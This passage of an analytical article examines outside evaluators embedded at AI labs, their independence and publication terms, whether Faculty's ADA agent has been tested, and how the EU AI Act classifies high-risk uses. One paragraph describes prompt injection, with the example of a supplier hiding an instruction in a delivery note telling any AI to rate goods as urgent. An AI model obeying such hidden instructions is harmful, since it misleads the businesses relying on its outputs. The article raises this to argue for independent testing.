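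Anthropic's better reply is that Accenture will not be the only organization with this kind of access. By October, Anthropic had started to give similar access to METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, and was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This gives Faculty a reason to be thorough, because people would notice if METR reported a serious problem that Faculty had looked for and missed.

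The specialists have conflicts too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum depend on donors close to the AI industry and exchange staff with it. One member's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's own standard for independence overlooks pending job offers and the hope of being invited back. Accenture also has an interest in being invited back, on top of its consulting business. Bak-Coleman's criticism is a good reason to want stricter rules for everyone, but Accenture should still follow the existing ones.

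The rules on what evaluators may publish could matter more than who the evaluators are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". A month later, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The measures discussed included having staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would directly affect Faculty if it also wanted to do this work for OpenAI.

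For comparison, OpenAI's agreements of 16 November were with four specialist organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, and no large consultancy. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Mowshowitz calls the partners credible but thinks the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

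Terms as specific as Apollo's would let readers judge how much weight to give a report by Faculty. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it said no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Does testing AI models make Frontier safe?

Anthropic's choice of Faculty is some evidence that Faculty's staff are skilled at testing language models. Those skills are relevant to one part of Frontier, an AI agent called ADA. ADA reads business data and calls on other tools, so it could be open to prompt injection, an attack that professional model testers know how to look for. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a supplier might put a sentence in a delivery note telling any AI system to rate the goods as urgent.

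Many of the errors that a system like Frontier can make, such as a forecast that misses a shared cause, have nothing to do with a language model. Finding them requires conventional statistical work on the customer's own data rather than red-teaming a chatbot.

Faculty also has to apply its testing skill to its own product. It does not say in its description of ADA whether the people who test models for Anthropic have tested ADA, what they tried, or how often they succeeded. Even if they have, Faculty would be assessing its own product. Anthropic invited evaluators in so that outsiders could verify what a company says about its own systems, and the same reasoning applies to Frontier. Faculty could invite another firm to attack ADA and publish the results, for a tiny fraction of what Accenture expects to spend on evaluating Claude.

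### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates most AI systems according to how they are used, so the same software can be almost unregulated in one Decision Space and high-risk in another. The Act applies to a London company if it sells its system in the EU or if customers use the system's output there. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

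Two routes lead to the high-risk category. One covers AI that is part of a product which already needs an outside safety assessment, or is itself such a product, as with many medical devices. The other is a list of uses that includes hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, essential public services, policing and critical infrastructure. Applied to the kinds of decision that Frontier supports or could support, the rules work out roughly as follows:

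| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Setting stock levels or dividing production between factories | No |
| Choosing how many trial sites to open | Generally no |
| Deciding how many packers to schedule | No |
| Giving tasks to individual packers according to their past behaviour | Yes |
| Forecasting how many beds a hospital will need | Generally no, unless the software is a medical device |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Yes |
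| Choosing which wind farm to connect first | Probably not |
| Acting as a safety component in running the electricity supply | Yes |
| Pricing life or health insurance for individuals | Yes |

Leaving the decision to a person does not take a system out of the category. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence the outcome, but a product designed to recommend decisions is unlikely to qualify. A system that profiles individuals for a listed use never qualifies.

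A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The customer has to assign trained and competent people to oversee it. The Act specifically requires the design to help these people remain aware of automation bias. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness will not be enough, since doctors trained in using AI still followed bad advice.

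Customers can also take on the seller's duties by accident. If a firm buys a twin to plan how many packers it needs and then adapts the twin to rank individual packers, the system now has a high-risk purpose, and the Act may treat the firm as the provider. This could happen with a product like Frontier, which lets customers build new applications on an existing twin.

The Act's bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as the language model behind an agent like ADA, began on 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August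 2028 respectively. Buyers should plan for the later dates but confirm them in the current text of the Act.
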